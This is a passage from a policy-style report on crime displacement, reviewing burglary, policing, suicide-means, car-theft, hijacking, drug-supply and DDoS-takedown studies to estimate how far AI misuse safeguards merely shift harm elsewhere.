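Suppose a council fits better locks in an area, and burglaries there fall from 200 a year to 120. In the surrounding streets they rise from 100 to 110, while a control area stays at 1,000. Relative to the control area's total, burglaries rise by 0.110 − 0.100 = 0.01 in the surrounding streets and change by 0.120 − 0.200 = −0.08 in the treated area. The weighted displacement quotient is 0.01 ÷ −0.08 = −0.125, which means displacement cancelled an eighth of the gain. The locks prevented 80 burglaries in the treated area, but 10 more took place nearby, so the net reduction is 70.

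A quotient between 0 and −1 means that displacement cancelled part of the gain. Below −1, displacement exceeded the gain, so the council would have done better to do nothing. A positive quotient indicates diffusion, and above 1 the benefit nearby exceeds the benefit in the treated area. These interpretations hold only if crime fell in the treated area. If crime rose in both areas, the quotient would also be positive, because it would divide one increase by another, and could be mistaken for diffusion.

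The result depends on the control area. If burglaries there had fallen from 1,000 to 900, the expected numbers without the locks would be 180 in the treated area and 90 nearby. The estimated number of burglaries prevented by the locks would then be 60 instead of 80, the nearby area would have 20 more than expected instead of 10, and the quotient would be −0.33. An evaluator with no control area could not tell which figure was right.

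The choice of nearby area also affects whether displacement can be detected. A count that averages 100 a year often varies by 10 through chance, so the rise from 100 to 110 is weak evidence of displacement. In an area with 1,000 burglaries a year, ten more would be even harder to detect. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* warns that too large an area can conceal displacement in this way. Ratcliffe and Breen add that a ring of fixed width may include streets beyond a river, a busy road or a gang boundary that offenders would not cross.

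The quotient also counts every crime equally. Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for police, calls displacement "benign" if it leaves people better off, as when robbers turn to petty theft or the same number of crimes is spread across a larger group instead of a few repeat victims. An intervention with a quotient of −1 could therefore still be worthwhile.

When the quotient is negative, its absolute value is the displaced fraction d, which lowers the score in Anderljung and Hazell's tradeoff. A d of 0.125 would lower the example image filter's score from 4 to 3.5, which hardly affects the decision. However, the 0.125 comes from an invented burglary scheme, and estimating d for AI misuse would require counts of offences broken down by the tool used.

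### Policing and larger areas

Guerette and Bowers excluded measures that relied mainly on police patrols. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) covered these, reviewing 44 studies of police work concentrated on areas smaller than a city, such as extra patrols at "hot spots" (places with a lot of crime) and crackdowns on drug dealing. Seventeen studies reported displacement to nearby areas, 24 reported none, and three were inconclusive.

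For 16 of the studies, Bowers and colleagues had enough data to calculate an odds ratio. They divided the number of crimes before the measure by the number after it in both the treated area and the control area, then divided the treated area's result by the control area's. A ratio above 1 means that crime in the treated area fell relative to the control area. Some studies allowed several calculations because they covered more than one offence or nearby area, so the team averaged the most favourable and least favourable results separately.

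In the treated areas the average ratio was between 1.15 and 1.39, which means 13% to 28% less crime than expected from the trend in the control areas. In the nearby areas it was between 1.04 and 1.14, or 4% to 12% less crime, but this fall was not statistically significant when averaged over 1,000 random combinations of results. These findings suggest that crime did not, on average, move to neighbouring streets, and that some of the benefit may have spread to them.

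Police patrols could reduce crime on nearby streets because offenders who are arrested and jailed can't commit crimes there. This explanation does not apply to locks, bank checks or AI safeguards. Bowers and colleagues cannot rule it out but think it unlikely, because situational measures, which mostly do not depend on arrests, gave similar results.

*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviews 65 studies, 27 of them randomised. Of 78 tests, 62 showed noteworthy falls in crime, and crime on the streets next to the hot spots was more likely to fall than rise. The review also mentions newer, less encouraging studies, including an experiment in Bogotá that found modest displacement.

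Carvalho and Guerra (2025), in *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?*, give more detail on the Bogotá experiment, which covered 1,919 street segments over eight months. Some segments received more police, more municipal services such as street-light repairs, or both. Its researchers estimated that about 872 crimes moved to nearby streets, while the extra patrols had a negligible effect where they took place. By contrast, Carvalho and Guerra's own study of 3,423 police roadblocks in Fortaleza, Brazil, found that violent crime fell by 35% around an average roadblock, with no sign of displacement within 1.5 kilometres. Violent crime rose by 6% just after the police left, but lower crime over the next few days offset the rise. They suspect that the roadblocks worked because drivers could not predict where or when the next one would appear.

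Offenders might respond differently when a measure covers a whole district instead of a few streets. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) reviews 43 studies of measures in medium-sized and large areas. A meta-analysis of 20 of them found that crime fell significantly in the treated areas, with no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits overall. Some displacement may still have occurred, but displacement large enough to cancel the gains should have been detected.

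These reviews overlap, so they don't independently confirm one another. Bowers and Guerette worked on two of them, and some studies appear in more than one. For example, Bowers and colleagues and Braga and colleagues both include an evaluation of police patrols against illegal guns in Kansas City.

### Why 26% and 55% do not conflict

CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reviewed studies published up to March 2021 of measures meant to deter crime. Of the 69 studies that looked for displacement, 38 (55%) found some. The 26% in Guerette and Bowers is a share of observations, whereas CREST counted studies that found any displacement, so the two figures can differ without conflicting. A study that checks for displacement five times has five chances to be included in CREST's 55%.

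Displacement can be counted per observation or per study. If ten evaluations each check four neighbouring areas and 10 of the 40 checks show displacement, the rate is 25% of observations. If those 10 checks come from six evaluations, the rate is 60% of studies. Guerette and Bowers had between five and six observations per study on average, so a large gap between the two percentages is to be expected. The two reviews also cover different measures, since CREST included police patrols.

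Older reviews produced very different figures depending on whether they counted any displacement or only substantial displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that Hesseling, in 1994, found no displacement in 40% of 55 studies, which implies some displacement in about 60%, close to CREST's figure. Eck, in 1993, found substantial displacement in only 3 of 33 studies, or 9%. Critics of situational crime prevention can therefore quote 60% and supporters 9% without misreporting the literature.

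CREST also found diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that looked for it (91%) and concluded that diffusion is more likely than displacement. This comparison is unreliable because researchers choose which effects to look for. They routinely check for displacement because critics raise it, but they may check for diffusion mainly when they already expect it, or when they notice that crime has fallen nearby and want to report it.

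Of the 44 policing studies, 19 reported diffusion, two reported that there was none, and 23 left the question open, mainly because they did not examine it. Diffusion was therefore reported in 90% of the studies that gave an answer, almost exactly CREST's figure, but in only 43% of all 44, against 39% for displacement. Bowers and colleagues conclude that evaluators are more likely to look for displacement than for diffusion. Their own calculation from crime counts, which does not depend on what the original researchers chose to report, showed only a small and uncertain benefit in nearby areas.

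### Which offenders move

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists the offender's motivation, familiarity with alternatives, and nearness to other opportunities as predictors of displacement. Each affects whether the reward on the new route exceeds its cost plus the cost of switching (B′ − C′ − s > 0).

Crime is worth more to strongly motivated offenders. People who steal to pay for drugs tend to turn to other crimes that pay for drugs, and career criminals will learn new skills if they have to. But a casual shoplifter will not travel to a distant supermarket just because the local one has improved its security. People who offend for money look for another crime that pays about as well, while those who act out of anger are reacting to a particular situation and usually stop when it changes. When London police closed streets and heavily patrolled a prostitution market, researchers found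 little sign that the women had moved elsewhere. Many had been in the trade only because it was an easy way to make money, and they gave it up.

Offenders prefer places, targets and tactics they already know, so blocked crime is less likely to move to places farther from the original location. Eck named this pattern "familiarity decay". The Center extends the idea to methods: the less a new tactic resembles the old one, the fewer offenders will adopt it. Even determined offenders need time to scout new areas or learn new techniques, so crime falls at least for a while.

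Displacement is also more likely when unprotected targets are nearby. Other criminals may prevent it, though, as drug dealers do when they defend their territory against newcomers. After police closed a street marijuana market in Newport News, Virginia, people claimed that it had moved, but the supposed new market was smaller and sold heroin, and nobody had seen any of the marijuana dealers there. The Center also cites a case from Sweden, where new identification rules for cheques greatly reduced cheque fraud, with no evidence of a rise in other crimes the fraudsters might have turned to.

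The predictors rest on theory and on cases like these. They indicate which offenders are more likely to move, but not what share of them will. Bowers and colleagues say researchers still need to investigate factors such as offenders' motives and conditions in the surrounding area.

### Changes of method and other gaps

Nearly half of Guerette and Bowers's observations concern whether crime moved to another place, and only 9% concern whether offenders changed methods. CREST found only three studies in which they did. Two involved better protection against burglary, such as stronger doors, and in the third, pirates changed tactics after ships and sea routes became better guarded. Ratcliffe and Breen describe a study of Philippine customs as a rare non-geographic example. After officials tightened their procedures, importers mostly found new methods of evading duty. Importers, unlike casual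 shoplifters, have a regular financial reason to keep looking for ways to evade controls.

The table also leaves out replacement by new offenders, because Guerette uses "displacement" only for changes that the same offenders make. CREST found one study of such replacement. After the port of Rotterdam improved its security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking by supplying access cards or information and helping smugglers get past the checks.

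Evaluators can also miss a change of method because of how they count crimes. Suppose a council gates the alleys behind a row of houses and burglars start to break in at the front. If the evaluator counts all burglaries in the row, the total falls by less than it would have without the switch, and the scheme looks weak. This total accounts for the displacement but doesn't show that it happened. If the evaluator counts only break-ins from the alley, the scheme looks better than it is. An AI company that counts refused requests has the same problem, because its count leaves out misuse that continues by other methods.

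Many of the studies have weak designs. Of the 44 policing studies, 25 compared crime before and after with no control area, so a general fall in crime could be mistaken for diffusion and a general rise for displacement. The five randomised studies mostly avoid this problem. In those studies, crime in nearby areas fell by about 13% relative to controls, so diffusion between places is probably real, at least for policing. Publication bias seems to be a smaller concern. Almost all the studies in the meta-analysis had been published, but the estimates for nearby areas barely changed when Bowers and colleagues corrected for missing studies.

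Most evaluations follow crime for less than two years, so they can miss offenders who take longer to adapt. They also rely heavily on police records. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that offenders may move to a jurisdiction whose data researchers can't obtain, or to crimes that seldom reach the police, such as internet fraud. Most of these evaluations would therefore count a street robber's switch to online fraud as a reduction in crime.

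Switching from one AI model to another is a change of method, the type of displacement for which only 49 observations exist. Those observations came from physical crimes, in which a new method usually requires new tools or skills, whereas switching online may take an offender very little effort or money. The reviews therefore give good reason to doubt that displacement is always complete, but very little basis for estimating d for an AI safeguard.

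## Natural experiments in removing a means of harm

The reviews contain few studies of offenders changing methods, so better evidence on what people do after losing a tool has to come from elsewhere. A natural experiment is a change that researchers did not arrange but can study by comparing the people, places or things it affected more with those it affected less. Five such changes made a tool or material harder to get or use: gas suppliers removed a poison from British homes, carmakers fitted better locks, airports began searching passengers, American officials cut off ingredients for methamphetamine, and a drug company made a painkiller harder to abuse. These changes resemble restrictions on an AI model more closely than street patrols do, because they targeted the means of harm.

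### Household gas and suicide

In the early 1960s, the gas piped into British homes contained carbon monoxide, which made it a means of suicide. Suppliers removed the carbon monoxide over the following decade, mainly as a result of switching from coal gas to gas made by cheaper processes, and then to natural gas. Suicide is not a crime in Britain, but criminologists took an interest because it is a deeply motivated act, so the objection that people blocked from one method will find another should apply strongly to it.

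*British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicide kept rising in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40% of suicides in 1963 and almost none by 1975. Clarke and Mayhew concluded that this was the clearest evidence yet that people do not simply switch to another method when an opportunity is blocked.

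Their figures give a rough estimate of d, the displaced fraction. Gas accounted for about 2,290 deaths in 1963, and other methods for about 3,430. By 1975 other methods accounted for nearly all of the 3,693 deaths. If deaths by other methods would otherwise have stayed level, about 260 were displaced from gas, or some 12% of the 1963 gas deaths.

The main dispute is whether total suicides would have stayed level if the gas had remained poisonous. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content fell, but that suicide by other methods generally rose, markedly so in some groups. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, offer an explanation other than people switching methods. Unemployment was rising, and between 1955 and 1980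 it had a correlation of 0.88 with suicide by methods other than gas. If they are right, suicide would have increased in the 1960s had the gas stayed poisonous, and detoxifying it saved more lives than the totals show. However, two series that both drift upwards will correlate whether or not one causes the other, and Kreitman and Platt call the link complex and probably indirect.

A later re-analysis, *Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (2000), found that among women and younger men, a rise in drug overdoses offset part of the fall in gas suicides. Among older men, overdoses rose only slightly, although doctors prescribed the more dangerous sedatives and antidepressants to them more often than to younger men. Having an alternative available was therefore not enough to make people use it. But suicide by every other method also fell among older men, which the change in the gas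 supply cannot explain. Something else was improving for them at the same time, so the gas change probably explains less of the fall in that group than it appears to.

The result is weaker outside England and Wales. Clarke and Mayhew's *Crime as Opportunity* (1989) found that total suicide fell much less in Scotland and rose in the Netherlands. They argued that a growing tendency to suicide in those countries had hidden the benefit, but they could not rule out displacement. Rates in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) help to separate the two explanations. In the Netherlands, gas suicides fell by 13.6 per million people between 1962 and 1973, while suicides by other methods rose by about 34 per million. Even if everyone who would have used gas had switched methods, that would explain only 40% of the rise,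 so suicide must have been increasing for other reasons. In Scotland, gas suicides fell by 4.0 per 100,000 and others rose by about 3.1, so up to three-quarters of the fall could have been displacement.

Lim and colleagues reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries of restrictions on gas, pesticides, medicines and car exhaust. Across 29 interventions, they found almost no relationship between the fall in suicide by the restricted poison and the change in suicide by other methods. The slope was −0.06, where full substitution would give −1. Suicide by other methods rose after gas detoxification in most of the countries they compared, but they concluded that these increases reflected the trends of the time. This conclusion is plausible but not proved, because only four of the studies properly modelled the trend before the restriction.

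The same review shows that removing a means of harm works better when the removal is complete. Gas suppliers changed the supply to every home, whereas catalytic converters, which remove carbon monoxide from car exhaust, reached only new cars. Japan only partly reduced the carbon monoxide in exhaust, and suicides by car exhaust doubled between 1974 and 1981 as more people bought cars. Suicides fell more often after pesticide bans than after rules limiting sales to licensed buyers. After Britain introduced such a licence for one weedkiller in 1972, suicides with it rose from 5–10 a year to 30 in 1977. Offering an AI model only to approved users resembles licensing, since the dangerous product stays in circulation.

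### Steering locks, immobilisers and older cars

West Germany required steering locks on all cars, old and new, in the early 1960s, and car theft fell sharply. Britain required them from 1971, but only on new cars. The 1976 Home Office study found that new cars fell from 20.9% of the vehicles taken in London in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but thieves turned to older cars and the total number of thefts did not fall. The comparison between the countries is crude because they differed in many other ways, but the shift from new cars to old ones within London is hard to explain except by the locks.

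The electronic immobiliser, which stops a car from starting without its own key, gave economists a better test. The European Union required it on all new cars from October 1998, and carmakers adopted it within about three years. *The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used Dutch records of thefts between 1995 and 2008 for 24 car models. It compared cars of the same model built before and after the device became standard, adjusting for the car's age, the year of manufacture and the calendar year. This removes most of the bias that arises because better-protected cars are also newer.

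Their working paper's estimates imply that the immobiliser cut thefts of cars that had it by 51% and thefts overall by 37%, although thefts of older cars rose. The paper gives the falls as 72% and 46%, and the rise as 26%, but these are changes in the logarithm of the theft rate, which overstate large falls when read as percentages. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), reports a net fall of 40%. It also reports that preventing one theft required fitting the device to 34 cars at €50 each, a total of €1,700. The working paper cites an estimate of €6,600 for the average social cost of a vehicle theft.

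On either set of figures, displacement to older cars cancelled about a third of the gain, and it mattered most in the early years. If immobilisers cut thefts of cars that have them by 51% and raise thefts of the rest by 30%, and all the cars were equally attractive to thieves to begin with, total theft falls by only about 10% when half the cars have the device and by about 43% when 90% do. Britain's steering locks may have disappointed partly because the Home Office assessed them after only two years.

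The device stopped some thieves more than others. The estimated effect was about twice as large for small, cheap cars as for mid-range ones, and for executive cars it was too small to distinguish from zero. Van Ours and Vollaard think this is because joyriders and people who need a lift home after a night out take cheap cars from the street and give up easily. Professionals stole keys from showrooms, restaurants and houses, or took the car away on a truck. Van Ours and Vollaard saw no sign that thieves had switched to motorcycles, because motorcycle thefts had been falling since 1995.

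About ten years after the immobiliser appeared, thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. Van Ours and Vollaard's Dutch data end at about that point, so their study measures the immobiliser's effect on theft before most thieves could have adapted. They assume that no other security feature spread as suddenly, and British figures on alarms and central locking support this.

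### Airport screening and hijacking

Hijackers seized or tried to seize 124 American airliners between 1968 and 1972. From 5 January 1973, the US government required airlines to search every passenger and all hand luggage for weapons. One hijacking took place that year and ten more in the next three years, according to Landes's *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*.

Six weeks after screening began, the United States and Cuba agreed to extradite or punish hijackers. This could also explain the fall in hijackings, since Cuba had been the usual destination. But the share of hijackers who wanted to go there had already dropped from 96% in 1969 to 25% in 1972, as word spread of how Cuba treated them. Hijackers who demanded a ransom and a parachute had replaced them. After the first of these escaped with $200,000, seventeen more tried and all failed, so some of the fall would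 have happened even without screening.

Landes also tested the idea that hijacking was a worldwide fad that had run its course. He used hijackings outside the United States to gauge the fad's strength, and estimated that halving it would have prevented 15% to 19% of American hijackings in the peak years. Raising the chance of catching a hijacker from 45% to 80% would have prevented 55% to 63%. He predicted that there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings over the next four years if nothing had changed after 1972. The working-paper version, *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976* (Landes 1977), put the cost at between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking deterred, without counting passengers' time.

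A longer study, *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005), analysed the time between attempts in 828 hijackings before 1986. Metal detectors and police at checkpoints reduced new attempts, but the security measures and laws examined significantly reduced only hijackings without a terrorist purpose. Hijackings also became more frequent after a run of successful ones, so preventing one hijacking may have prevented others, a kind of diffusion of benefits. The data leave out anyone caught before the security gate, so part of the fall in recorded attempts came from screening catching people rather than deterring them.

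Terrorists seem to have switched to other kinds of attack when one kind became harder. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) modelled several kinds of international terrorist attack together, using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988, to see whether one rose as another fell. After airports installed metal detectors, plane hijackings fell, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. Fortifying American embassies similarly reduced sieges but increased assassinations. Enders told Bocchino in *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* that terrorists replaced hijackings with other complex attacks one for one.

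CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, summarises a 2006 review by Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley that pooled five such studies. Airport security was followed by about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period, and the combined effect was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they largely cover the same history, and the 1973 change is a single event.

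The two lines of research are hard to reconcile. If screening failed to reduce terrorist hijackings, as Dugan and colleagues found, terrorists had less reason to look for a substitute, and the rise in kidnappings needs another explanation. Clauset, Heger and colleagues (2010) suggest several in *The Strategic Calculus of Terrorism*, including that terrorist groups change tactics to compete with one another or in response to public opinion. But the lack of a significant fall in terrorist hijackings does not prove that there was none. Displacement among terrorists after 1973 is likely, but the one-for-one figure is less certain than it sounds.

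For the non-terrorists, no close substitute existed. Someone who wanted a free flight to Cuba could not get it by kidnapping a diplomat.

### Methamphetamine ingredients

Illegal laboratories in the 1990s made methamphetamine from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which also have legal uses in medicines. In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two suppliers that had apparently provided more than half of the ingredients used nationwide. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia (2009) studied the effects, mainly in California, in *The War on Drugs*.

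The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and the share of arrested people who tested positive by 55%. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests came close to their old levels within eighteen months. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially even while the drug was scarce.

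In this case the producers substituted, finding other suppliers and turning to pseudoephedrine from cold medicines, which US law controlled more loosely until 1997. The study has no unaffected area to compare with California, since the shortage was national. Its strongest evidence is the timing. Price, purity and hospital admissions all changed within months of the closures, and few other causes could have moved all three together and then reversed.

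Researchers disagree about which intervention caused the 1995 fall. James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu (2003), in a study of hospital admissions in western states, linked it to a federal rule on ephedrine products that took effect that August. They found that rules on the ingredients used by large laboratories reduced admissions, while a rule aimed at small laboratories had little effect. Whichever intervention caused the fall, admissions started to rise again.

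Later restrictions had the same weakness. When states limited sales of cold medicines in the mid-2000s, the number of methamphetamine laboratories fell by 36%, but *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2014) found no detectable change in use of the drug. Imports from Mexico replaced what small home laboratories had made. After Mexico also restricted the ingredients, producers there switched to a process that did not need them.

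The two suppliers of 1995 were a choke point only briefly, because the trade was profitable enough for others to take it up. A supplier's market share at the time of the intervention is a poor predictor of how quickly someone else can replace it.

### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a prescription opioid that releases its dose slowly. People who misused it crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version much harder to crush or dissolve. This is the most similar of the five cases to a safeguard on an AI model, because patients could still get the drug and use it as before, while misuse became harder.

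Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared American states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the pill's 2010 reformulation, which should have had more effect where misuse was higher. OxyContin misuse did fall more in those states, but heroin deaths began to rise faster there immediately after the reformulation. In the working paper, they attributed as much as 80% of the growth in heroin deaths since 2010 to the reformulation. Nationally, heroin deaths rose from about 3,000 in 2010 to about 13,000 in 2015.

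States with a lot of OxyContin misuse may have been heading for a heroin problem even without the new pill, because heroin was becoming easier to get and officials were closing Florida clinics that sold prescriptions freely. But Alpert and colleagues found that earlier misuse of other prescription painkillers did not predict the rise in heroin deaths in the same way, which makes a general opioid problem a less likely cause. Interviews with users support their conclusion. Theodore Cicero, Matthew Ellis and Hilary Surratt (2012) surveyed people entering treatment for opioid dependence and found that the share naming OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6% to 12.8% in 21 months. Of the 103 people they questioned further, 24% had found a way to keep misusing the new pill and 66% had switched to another opioid, most often heroin. The sample includes only people dependent enough to seek treatment,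 so it leaves out casual users who may have stopped.

William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached a similar result using a different method. They looked for the month when national trends broke and found it just after the new pill arrived. They calculated that each prescription opioid death prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

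The net effect then worsened. Powell and Pacula (2021) followed the same states for longer and found that those with the most OxyContin misuse before 2010 later had larger rises in deaths from fentanyl, a much stronger opioid. They argue that the reformulated pill enlarged the illegal market, and that sellers in this larger market then changed what they sold. Counting only OxyContin misuse would have made the change look successful throughout.

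### Why some gains lasted

The table compares the cases, with airport screening divided by motive. The last column gives the rough share of prevented harm that moved elsewhere. These shares come from different measures and are too imprecise to rank neighbouring rows.

| Case | Closeness of the substitute | Commitment of users | Could suppliers or offenders adapt? | Harm from the substitute | Share displaced |
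|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household gas, England and Wales | Other methods existed, but few people turned to them | Strong, but often short-lived | No | About the same | Around 12%, if other trends were flat |
| Immobilisers | Older cars, until owners scrapped them | Low for joyriders, high for professionals | Yes, after about ten years | About the same | Around a third |
| Screening, non-terrorist hijackers | None close | Mixed | No | Little sign of any | Probably small |
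| Screening, terrorists | Kidnapping and assassination | High | Yes | Sometimes worse | Possibly all |
| Methamphetamine ingredients | Other sources of the same ingredients | High, among users and producers | Yes, within months | The same drug | Nearly all after 18 months |
| OxyContin | Heroin, a drug of the same class | High, because of dependence | Yes, heroin dealers already existed | Worse | All, measured in deaths |

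Strength of motive alone does not explain the pattern. Few motives are stronger than the wish to die, yet most people affected by the gas change seem not to have switched to another method. Lim and colleagues note that many suicide attempts are impulsive and that a delay improves the chance of survival. By contrast, opioid dependence and a drug producer's wish for income return every day. A measure that only delays people is effective if the motive fades during the delay.

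It also matters whether anyone profits from restoring the supply. No one made money by putting carbon monoxide back into household gas, but methamphetamine producers and heroin dealers already had customers, and restrictions raised the price they could charge. People can distribute free open-weight models without paying customers. Criminal services that sell access to altered models do need them, and refusals by the main providers would send them business.

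The German and British steering locks differed in coverage, as did the changes to domestic gas and car exhaust. Restricting API models while comparable open-weight models remain available is like fitting locks only to new cars, but the comparison understates the problem in one respect. Owners scrap old cars, so the immobiliser eventually covered nearly the whole Dutch fleet. Copies of a model do not wear out, and developers keep publishing better ones.

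Short-lived gains can still be worth having. The methamphetamine shortage roughly halved hospital admissions at its peak. The interruption lasted four to eighteen months, about as long as the period Toner wants governments to use as an adaptation buffer. American authorities did not use the 1995 interruption to close the pseudoephedrine route, which they first restricted two years later.

The effect of changing OxyContin depended on what dependent users turned to next. A slower change combined with more treatment might have prevented some of the deaths, but no one has tested that combination. With AI, the equivalent mistake would be to push people from a provider that can see and report dangerous requests to a model that nobody monitors, although switching chatbots does not expose someone to a more dangerous product in the way that switching to heroin does.

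Enders told Bocchino that protecting one kind of target encourages terrorists to choose another, whereas cutting off their money, weapons and recruits hinders every kind of attack. This favours controlling what all routes to a harm share, such as the launderer in a voice-cloning fraud, over controlling any one tool. The approach has limits, since every methamphetamine producer needed the ingredients and the trade still replaced its main suppliers within months.

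## Studies of online takedowns and payment blocks

If moving an online criminal operation is effectively free, as Ife, Davies and colleagues suggest, the switching cost s is close to zero, and closing a website or an account should set offenders back a few hours at most. Researchers can test this more easily than most claims about displacement because many online attacks leave records that can be counted worldwide, whereas a burglar who moves to another town often drops out of the data.

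Much of the best evidence concerns distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks for hire, which flood a website or home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks for a few dollars a month to people with little technical skill, such as gamers who want to push an opponent offline or teenagers disrupting an online exam. The trade is a useful parallel for AI misuse because the customer rents a harmful capability over the internet.

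Booters often send a small request to a badly configured server and forge the victim's address as the sender. The server, known as a reflector, then sends a much larger reply to the victim. Researchers run decoy reflectors, which record the requests without passing on the traffic.

### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

The largest police operation against booters up to that time began on 14 December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domain names (web addresses) belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. On 5 May 2023 it seized 13 more, belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had lost a domain in December and come back. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured what happened after the seizures. Some of the researchers had ranked the booters for the police beforehand, which gave them unusual access to data and perhaps an interest in the operation's success,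 but their conclusions are mostly discouraging.

The team used three kinds of data: web traffic, attack counts, and online posts and messages. The police redirected the seized domains to a warning page hosted by the team, which logged 20.7 million requests by the end of July 2023. For traffic to other booters, the team used estimates from the web analytics company Similarweb, which correlated closely with the team's own logs (0.81). It counted attacks using four sources: two networks of decoys called Hopscotch and AmpPot, 32.9 million alerts supplied by the network security company NETSCOUT, and the running totals that booters publish to impress customers, which the team copied from 207 sites every Monday. It also read 1,704 posts on Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, and collected about 34,000 messages from booters' Telegram channels.

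Each count of attacks is flawed in a different way. Decoys miss attacks that don't use reflectors, NETSCOUT's alerts leave out minor attacks, and booters can exaggerate their numbers. Agreement among the four counts is therefore stronger evidence than any one of them.

After the December seizures, 25 of the 48 booters returned, half of them within 19 hours, and the other 23 never did. Most of those that returned changed only the ending of their domain name, for example from .com to .net. After the May seizures, all 11 came back, half of them within 42 hours. After registering a new domain, operators typically took eight hours to get the site running in December and two in May, which suggests that they had prepared. The share of seized domains that had been registered in the United States fell from 88% in December to 69% in May.

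The booters that returned were back online within days under almost the same names, but their customers were slower to return. The seized domains had drawn 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, and two weeks later the replacements drew about 5,000. Vu and colleagues put the loss at 80% to 90%, though their rounded daily figures imply 75% to 80%. Part of the loss came from booters that quit, since only 31 domains replaced the 49 seized, but visits per domain still fell by roughly two-thirds.

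### What happened to the number of attacks

To separate the effect of the seizures from ordinary ups and downs, Vu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the weekly counts. In simplified form:

log(expected attacks) = trend + time of year + β × (1 during the weeks after a seizure, otherwise 0)

The seizure multiplies the expected number of attacks by e^β. For Hopscotch, β was −0.499 after the December seizures, so there were 39% fewer attacks than expected (e^−0.499 ≈ 0.61). The table converts the other estimates in the same way. Estimates marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

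| Source of the count | After the December 2022 seizures | After the May 2023 seizures | Christmas 2021, with no seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | −39% | +27% (n.s.) | −37% |
| AmpPot decoys | −43% | −33% (n.s.) | +24% (n.s.) |
| NETSCOUT, attacks of the kind booters favour | −16% | +3% (n.s.) | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | −13% | 0% (n.s.) | −9% (n.s.) |

Attacks fell significantly on all four counts in December. Vu and colleagues summarise the fall as 20% to 40%. Attacks recovered within about six weeks, and the Hopscotch count then rose above its earlier level. NETSCOUT's count of other kinds of attack did not fall significantly, which suggests that the seizures affected booters specifically.

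The last column weakens the evidence that the December seizures had an effect. At Christmas 2021, with no takedown, two of the four counts fell by about as much as they did a year later. Vu and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as an upper limit. Their choice of period could also exaggerate the effect, because they tried different start and end dates and kept those that fitted best.

The May seizures had no clear effect on the number of attacks. The decoy counts are too noisy to rule out a moderate fall, but NETSCOUT's count and the booters' own totals are precise enough to make a fall of more than about 10% unlikely.

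Attacks recovered even though the sites that returned lost most of their visitors. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both rounds of seizures. New, smaller booters also set up, though none captured much of the market. About a quarter of the internet addresses that reached the warning page had visited more than one seized booter, so at least that share of customers probably already knew several and could switch to another. Measured by total attacks, displacement was close to complete after six weeks, although individual operators had lost a great deal.

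The difference between December and May fits the distinction between opportunistic and committed offenders. Operators who gave up easily quit in December. One wrote on Telegram that the income was risky and unsustainable, and another offered their site's source code for sale. By May, most of the remaining targets were operators who had already rebuilt once. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may remove only weakly committed operators, or that dispersing the rest takes more rounds of takedowns than the police had carried out.

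The police also tried to make customers distrust the market. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) set up fake booters that let people register and then showed them a warning. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits around the time of the December seizures, but few after about a week. In the two months after December, messages in the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 a week to 300. On Hack Forums, people wrote more about the risk of arrest than they had five years earlier, when they mostly mocked the British police as incapable. These posts are weak evidence that the fake sites changed anyone's mind, because there are few of them and the forum's users were already losing interest in booters.

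### Two accounts of the 2018 takedown

On 19 December 2018, the FBI announced that it had seized 15 booter domains and arrested three operators. Two teams measured the effect and came to different conclusions.

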